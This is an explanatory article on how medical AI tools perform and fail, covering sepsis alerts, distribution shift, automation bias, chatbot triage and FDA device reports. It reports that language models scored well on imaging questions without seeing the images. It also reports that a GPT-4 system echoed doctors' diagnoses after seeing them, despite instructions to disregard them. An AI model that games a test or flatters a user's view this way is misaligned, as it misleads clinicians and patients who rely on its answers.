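Sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33 per cent. Specificity was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83 per cent. Sepsis occurred in 6.6 per cent of stays, a share known as the prevalence. Bayes' rule combines these three figures into the positive predictive value:

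PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Correct alerts occurred in 0.33 × 0.066, or about 0.022, of all stays, and false alerts in 0.17 × 0.934, or about 0.159. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore 0.022 / 0.181, or 12 per cent, which is about one in eight.

Most alerts were false because hospital stays without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one alert in three would be correct on a ward where a fifth of patients had sepsis, and about one in 26 on a ward where 2 per cent did.

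The alerts gave doctors very little information about who had sepsis. Before checking for an alert, a doctor could put any patient's chance of sepsis at 6.6 per cent. An alert raised that to 12 per cent, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4 per cent. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic objected to the alert threshold the researchers had used. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have caught even fewer cases than the third it caught at the researchers' threshold.

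The model also did poorly on the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The Epic model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own studies.

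Some of that gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Billing codes record what the hospital charged for, so they are a poor guide to when the patient fell ill.

### Shortcuts

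A model can also learn to predict a disease from clues that have nothing to do with it, because training rewards any pattern that correlates with the label. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. Images from that machine look slightly different and come from sicker people, so a model can improve its score by recognising the machine. It would then do badly at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone.

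Epic's first sepsis model included antibiotic orders among its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alarm based partly on those orders can be right without telling them anything new. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list the use of antibiotic orders among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

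Researchers can test for such a shortcut by removing the clue. Wong and colleagues did this for the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022. They discarded every score that came after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The AUC at the four health systems they studied fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so the newer model does not rely solely on signs that staff already suspect sepsis.

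Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take shortcuts too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models scored highly on medical imaging tests without access to the images. The wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

### A different hospital

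Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the cases it is used on. Even a change of camera can cause it. Li and Wang describe an experiment on a model that classifies thyroid cells on microscope slides. Its AUC fell from 0.978 on images from a slide scanner to 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same 100 slides. Varying the colours of the images in training raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment used so few slides.

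Moving a model to another hospital changes many things, including the patients and how soon staff run tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of Epic's first model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance.

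For its second version, Epic changed the type of model and let each hospital adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025. To compare the two versions fairly, they set each version's threshold at each site so that it caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Model and setting | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
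|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Epic's own studies | 0.76–0.83 | | |
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Second version, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours.

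The sepsis model also performed differently from hospital to hospital. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so an alarm set at a threshold copied from another hospital could perform very differently. The model did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department and worse at large referral centres, where more patients developed sepsis later in a complicated stay.

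Better versions also take time to replace worse ones. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### The person holding the probe

An ultrasound program analyses whatever image the operator gives it. In a trial at a Copenhagen hospital, 20 people scanned the same five patients (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*). The operators were eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each patient had a thyroid nodule, and one nodule was cancerous. Each operator picked the image they thought best, and S-Detect, a program built into Samsung's ultrasound machines, labelled the nodule as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

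The program's accuracy averaged 71.3 per cent, but it ranged from 40 per cent with some operators to 100 per cent with others. The patients and the machines were the same, so the differences had to come from how the operators scanned and which image they chose.

Each operator had only five patients, so 40 per cent means two right answers and 100 per cent means five. A rough calculation from the program's results on each patient suggests that luck alone would produce a range about this wide, even if all 20 operators were equally skilled. Experience made no clear difference. The program was right 74.4 per cent of the time for the students and 72.2 per cent for the senior trainees. The trial is good evidence that different images of the same nodule can get different diagnoses, but it does not show that training the operators would fix the problem.

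The program recognised the cancer in only 15 per cent of scans, the most serious result and another that the average obscures. If it had called every nodule benign, it would have been right 80 per cent of the time, which is better than its actual average, but it would have found no cancers.

The same product looked far better in a study of stored cases. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, compared it with junior sonographers on 115 nodules with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or surgery. S-Detect's accuracy was 89.6 per cent, against 77.4 per cent for the sonographers, and its sensitivity was 98.4 per cent.

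The Copenhagen result rests on a single tumour, so we can't infer the program's general sensitivity from it. Most operators' images led to the same wrong answer, which suggests that this tumour was hard for the model no matter how it was scanned. But Edström and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, very experienced operators usually did the scanning and chose the best image for the program. Those studies therefore don't show how an ordinary user's scanning or choice of image can spoil the result.

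### What language models leave out

A language model writes a plausible continuation of the text it receives, which may be false or incomplete. Models sometimes invent findings, and Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite cases of models confidently describing images they were never given. But in recent medical tests, omissions are the more common danger.

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models about patients with digestive symptoms. Missing knowledge accounted for 32.3 per cent of the errors of an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, but only 4.2 per cent of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The better models mostly failed to use the information they were given, which more medical knowledge would not have prevented. GPT-4o ignored important clues in 72.9 per cent of its wrong answers,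 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet misinterpreted them in 54.7 per cent.

The NOHARM benchmark provides the most detailed measurement of how dangerous such errors are. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, working with a team led from Stanford and Harvard, built its 100 cases in ten specialties from questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefit outweighed the harm. A model made an error by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme rating.

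Researchers tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The specialised tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst system was somewhat safer than no advice.

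These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not injuries to real patients. The program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might add anyway. The true rate of harm is therefore probably lower. Still, omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the screen shows that a needed test is missing, whereas a doctor can see a wrong drug and reject it.

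Irrelevant details also affected the models' advice. The researchers made ten altered versions of each case, changing details that a specialist had confirmed should not affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on these versions.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined nearly 1,500 answers from a system for primary care in Africa. Reviewers found major gaps or misleading information in 1.6 per cent of them. In one, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb. The system was also useful, since 94 per cent of its answers added something to the clinician's own diagnosis. But at a clinic that sees 50 patients a day, that error rate would mean a seriously flawed answer nearly every day.

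### Better than doctors on average

On 30 April 2026, the journal *Science* published a study in which a language model outperformed doctors on several kinds of medical reasoning. An earlier version, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models. The most realistic used the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) gives the number in the published paper as 76. The model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, using only what the record contained at that point. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

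| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lead was largest when patients arrived and the least information was available. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026).

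This is strong evidence that the model was better on average at this task, but the averages don't show which patients the model and the doctors each got wrong. On arrival, the model missed 27 of the 79 diagnoses and the first doctor missed 36. If the doctor also missed all 27 of the model's misses, relying on the model instead would have given nine more patients a correct diagnosis without any patient losing one. If the two never missed the same patient, the net gain would still have been nine, but 36 patients would have gained a correct diagnosis and 27 would have lost one.

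There is some evidence that people and models make different mistakes. In a randomised study for NOHARM, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. If the doctors who used it had added every suggestion it made to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the model alone.

An average also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose a doctor makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases, one of them deadly, and a model makes 20, three of them deadly. The model is more accurate, but its mistakes cause more deaths. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, an early version of o1 got full marks for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 occasions, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced doctors. Despite those marks, the model's initial lists of possible diagnoses sometimes left out ones too dangerous to miss, and it was not significantly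 better than the doctors at including them. With only 18 cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a similar split. Language models usually named the right final diagnosis once they had all the information. When asked earlier for a list of diagnoses to consider, they failed to give a fully correct answer more than 80 per cent of the time. This standard is harsh because one missing diagnosis makes the whole answer a failure, but that diagnosis may be the one that would have prompted an urgent test.

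In these tests, the models also worked from records in which clinicians had already decided what to ask, examine and write down. Rodman told Narang that language models are good at combining information a doctor has already gathered, but much worse at other work, such as examining patients or noticing hesitation in their voices. A model that beats doctors at interpreting a record may still do badly when the record leaves out the decisive sign.

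Finally, a model's mistakes can spread further than a doctor's, because a fault in a widely used model can recur at every hospital that installs it. A doctor's blind spot endangers that doctor's own patients, and colleagues with different habits may notice it.

### What a hospital can check for itself

Local validation means running a model on a hospital's own patients and comparing its answers with their eventual diagnoses. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis models without doing this. Published research often gives these health systems little other evidence that a model will work on their patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 21 studies of AI in intensive care, mostly for heart patients. About three-quarters of those studies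 included no test on outside data.

A local check is good at finding common problems, such as a threshold that is wrong for the hospital's patients or more alerts than nurses can handle. It can also reveal gaps caused by the hospital's own routines. Epic's second sepsis model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before then, compared with 10 per cent at Emory. With enough patients, a hospital can also compare groups. Wong and colleagues looked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found none beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain.

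But a hospital that uses the wrong label will repeat the developer's mistake. The health-cost model, for example, would have passed a check against a hospital's own bills. The sepsis study has a milder version of this problem. It counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm would most help patients whose sepsis nobody recognised, but the study counted them as not having it and recorded a correct answer if the model missed it too.

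Using an alarm can also distort its evaluation. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later define the case as sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, although the older alarm was already in use before then. Hospitals can avoid the problem by first running a model without showing anyone its scores. The four health systems could not do this with both versions at once because they depended on the alerts for patient care.

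A single hospital may have too few patients with a disease to measure a model's accuracy precisely. If a model catches 30 of 50 sepsis patients, its measured sensitivity is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to expose a very bad model, but it may not include anyone with a rare form of the disease.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that models can get worse as documentation, treatment and the mix of patients change. For thyroid models, Li and Wang recommend tracking changes in ultrasound machines, software and operators. They also recommend following up patients who never had surgery, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

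Even a model that passes every accuracy check may not improve anyone's health. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died after hospitals installed the better sepsis model. Whether deaths fall depends on what doctors and nurses do when the alert arrives.

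## How a wrong AI diagnosis reaches the patient

A wrong AI diagnosis hurts a patient only if someone acts on it and nobody corrects the decision in time. False alarms are easier to correct than missed diseases because they lead to more tests. If a program wrongly flags a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist agrees, the woman has a frightening few weeks while she returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy, but these will usually show that she has no cancer. If the program wrongly clears the mammogram and the radiologist agrees, nobody orders another test, and the cancer may go undetected until she notices a lump herself a year later.

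In both cases, the patient's main protection is a doctor who disagrees with the machine.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

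| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every AI suggestion would have got 28 of the 40 cases right, or 70 per cent. The very experienced radiologists did only slightly better than that, and the others did worse.

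The fall from about 80 to 20 per cent overstates the harm from the wrong advice, because the study had no unaided readings for comparison. The right advice probably raised the 80 per cent, and some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate anyway. A wrong rating also doesn't always affect the patient, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step. But inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow advice that rated an image as too suspicious, a mistake that leads to needless biopsies.

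In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false marks therefore changed some readers' conclusions. With so few readers, the study is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still misread more than half of the images where the AI's advice was wrong.

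### Why explanations helped so little

A doctor who could see why a model reached its answer might notice when the reason was bad. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked developers to make a model's logic visible for this purpose.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a study published in *JAMA*. Each participant decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present in nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Two cases came with no advice, six with advice from an AI, and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

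The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

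The Hospitalist reported that participants made the right diagnosis 73 per cent of the time without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, though the difference between those two drops could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions the patient did not have.

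These figures are a better guide to net harm than those from the mammography study because they include a baseline without AI. The loss from a biased model was about four times the gain from an ordinary one. Doctors would therefore do better without a model that behaved like the biased one in more than about a fifth of cases and like the ordinary one in the rest.

Jabbour had expected participants to spot the faulty heatmaps, which she considered obvious. One reason they did not is that nearly 67 per cent of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Those participants had no reason to look for a shortcut. A heatmap also shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not how, so a doctor can easily supply a sensible explanation that may not be the real one.

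Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The other two forms produced no clear improvement.

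In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning gave the model's answer 30.4 per cent of the time when the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, compared with 30.6 per cent for radiologists who saw only the diagnosis. These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis, but the benefit to radiologists remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

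Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its first suggestion 80 per cent of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Medical schools teach doctors to compare several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, but a finished list may give the impression that someone has already made the comparison. The percentages for the different formats are only roughly comparable because the model made its mistakes on different cases in each.

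### Doctors trained to use AI

If doctors don't know how models fail, an obvious remedy is to teach them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

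Physicians given AI advice with no inserted errors scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors inserted in half the cases scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases without errors, they correctly diagnosed about 62 per cent of the cases with errors.

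Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted it. The effect on those who read a flawed answer was therefore probably larger than the averages show.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that 20 hours of training was not enough. Older research also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. A course can teach a doctor that models make mistakes, but she still has to judge whether a particular answer is wrong, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The surest way to check is to work through the case herself, which takes up the time the advice was supposed to save.

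In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw a two-part nudge. One part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each answer, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

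This result is promising. The traffic light showed doctors which answers to check, which neither a course nor a heatmap had done. But Qazi and colleagues tested the light together with a general warning, so nobody knows how much the warning contributed. The errors were also artificial. The three models doing the checking had not made these errors and could spot them fairly easily. A real error may come from a gap that all the models share because they learned from similar medical texts. They would then give the wrong answer a green light, and a doctor might trust it more than if she had seen no light.

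In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch, who co-led the mammography study, suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions. This may lead them to check more, but it doesn't help them decide what to check.

### Who answers first

Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. A safeguard that makes doctors more suspicious of all AI advice could therefore do patients as much harm as good.

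Having the doctor commit to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer might help with both problems, because she would then have something to compare it with. Seeing the answer first may anchor her, which means that her own judgement stays close to it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses before the doctor did. In the other, the doctor answered first, pasted her answer and the case into the system, and could then revise her answer. The system also summarised where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed.

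Doctors scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources, 82 per cent when the AI came second and 85 per cent when it came first. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

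This does not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer, because the AI scored nearly 90 per cent on its own and the researchers inserted no errors. A doctor who anchored on its answer would usually benefit, but would be misled when the AI was wrong. Even in this study, when doctors consulted the AI second, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases and rose in 36 per cent.

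The trial's most useful finding is that the AI tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses once it had seen them. Everett and colleagues found all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in the AI's supposedly separate analysis in 3 per cent of the sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48 per cent when it had already seen the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to disregard that answer. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her diagnosis may therefore get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation.

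Hospitals can avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the doctor write down her diagnosis first, then having the AI analyse the case without access to what she wrote. Software then compares the two results. This takes longer than reading the AI's answer, and a busy hospital will be tempted to skip the first step.

Human review of AI diagnoses also depends on doctors who can still do the work unaided. In a study Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed in the meantime. If the effect is real, doctors become less able to catch the AI's mistakes the longer they use it.

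### Patients who ask a chatbot

When a patient consults a chatbot at home, no doctor checks the answer before she reads it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well this works in a randomised study of nearly 1,300 British adults. They read medical scenarios that doctors had written, then had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they normally would.

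Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group.

Most of the models' medical knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and the models did not always ask about them. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition among several others, and the user picked the wrong one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care.

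The participants were imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But a high score on a test that supplies a complete, clear description is still weak evidence of how well a model will advise a patient who describes her own stomach ache.

Newer products can also fail when the description is complete. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions. In emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough 52 per cent of the time. These cases included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The failure rate for real users may differ, because a model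 that has to choose from fixed levels of urgency can score much worse than one answering in its own words, and a real conversation allows follow-up questions.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. It is concerned that patients, doctors and hospital staff increasingly rely on general-purpose chatbots that nobody has validated for medical use and that regulators do not treat as medical devices. It cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. ECRI reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

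ECRI's ranking reflects experts' judgement of which dangers most need attention. ECRI does not claim that chatbots have injured more people than any other technology, and nobody has the data to show it. A patient who stays at home on a chatbot's bad advice may die without telling anyone she had used one. Many of the people who went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to are also missing from the data.

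### Injuries reported to the regulator

More records exist for medical devices, because manufacturers must file a report with the FDA when a device may have contributed to a serious injury. Reuters found in a February 2026 investigation that the FDA had received at least 1,401 such reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on its list of devices containing AI. Only about 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total can also include faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable or a cracked screen.

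The most serious reports in the investigation concerned the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Although TruDi does not diagnose, its errors reach patients the same way a wrong diagnosis does, when a doctor acts on them. The surgeon has even less opportunity to check than a radiologist does, because the instrument is out of sight and a few millimetres can separate the sinus from an artery or the brain.

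Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning program to TruDi in 2021, when the device had been on sale for about three years. Until then, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025, it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, with at least ten people injured. In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed.

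Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries, and that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

Integra is right that such reports do not establish a cause. Surgeons can also injure an artery without any navigation system. The increase would be stronger evidence if surgeons had used TruDi about as often in both periods, but the reports do not include the number of operations. If use grew tenfold, much of the increase could have happened without any change in safety. The rise is a good reason to investigate the software, but it is not enough to show that the software was at fault. An engineer could learn much more from the system's logs and from scans showing where the instruments were.

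Reuters also cited a study of recalls, which are firmer evidence because the manufacturer or the regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices and, in a 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules.

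Early recalls suggest that hospitals are receiving devices with faults that more testing could have caught, and many of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. However, a recall may require only a software update, and it does not mean that anyone was hurt. Software makers can also find and correct faults faster than makers of devices such as artificial hips, so some recalls would happen sooner.

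### What the Swedish screening trial did differently

The best evidence that AI advice can help patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. The trial assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI.

Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that the number of readings fell by 44 per cent. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

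Counting only the cancers found at screening could overlook those that the AI led radiologists to miss, so the MASAI trial also tracked interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the data make an increase of more than about 18 per cent unlikely. If automation bias had caused radiologists to miss cancers on anything like the scale of the laboratory results, interval cancers should have increased.

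The task the trial gave the AI probably explains much of this. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The 44 per cent saving implies that two radiologists read about one mammogram in eight.

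So the software's score mainly determined how much human attention an image received. A score that was too high took up the time of a second radiologist, who might well dismiss the suspicion, while an image with too low a score was still read by one radiologist. In the laboratory study, the suggested rating directly answered the question the radiologist had to decide, and nobody was there to correct her if she accepted a wrong one.

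The software was also much more reliable than the advice in the laboratory, where 30 per cent of the test suggestions were deliberately wrong. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers screening found.

That leaves about one in eight such cancers with a lower score, and in the Swedish workflow a single radiologist would have to find them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave radiologists decision support, so the AI would still influence that radiologist. Some women in the trial may well have had a cancer missed because a low score reassured the only person looking. MASAI compared totals, so it shows that any such losses were smaller than the gains, but not how many there were.

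ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, removed that influence by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional double reading. The design protects against automation bias better than MASAI's, but it doesn't save radiologists time, and saving time is the main reason many screening programmes want AI.

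The value of the extra cancers found in MASAI is still disputed. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes it as a sign of real benefit that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The results support this caution, since AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Later screening would have found some of the other extra cancers, perhaps while they were still treatable, and some might never have caused harm.

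Evidence from other parts of medicine is also more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that marked possible growths on the live video raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A false mark means the doctor has to look again at a patch of bowel. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. Researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though it doesn't show how they would have responded to a serious error.

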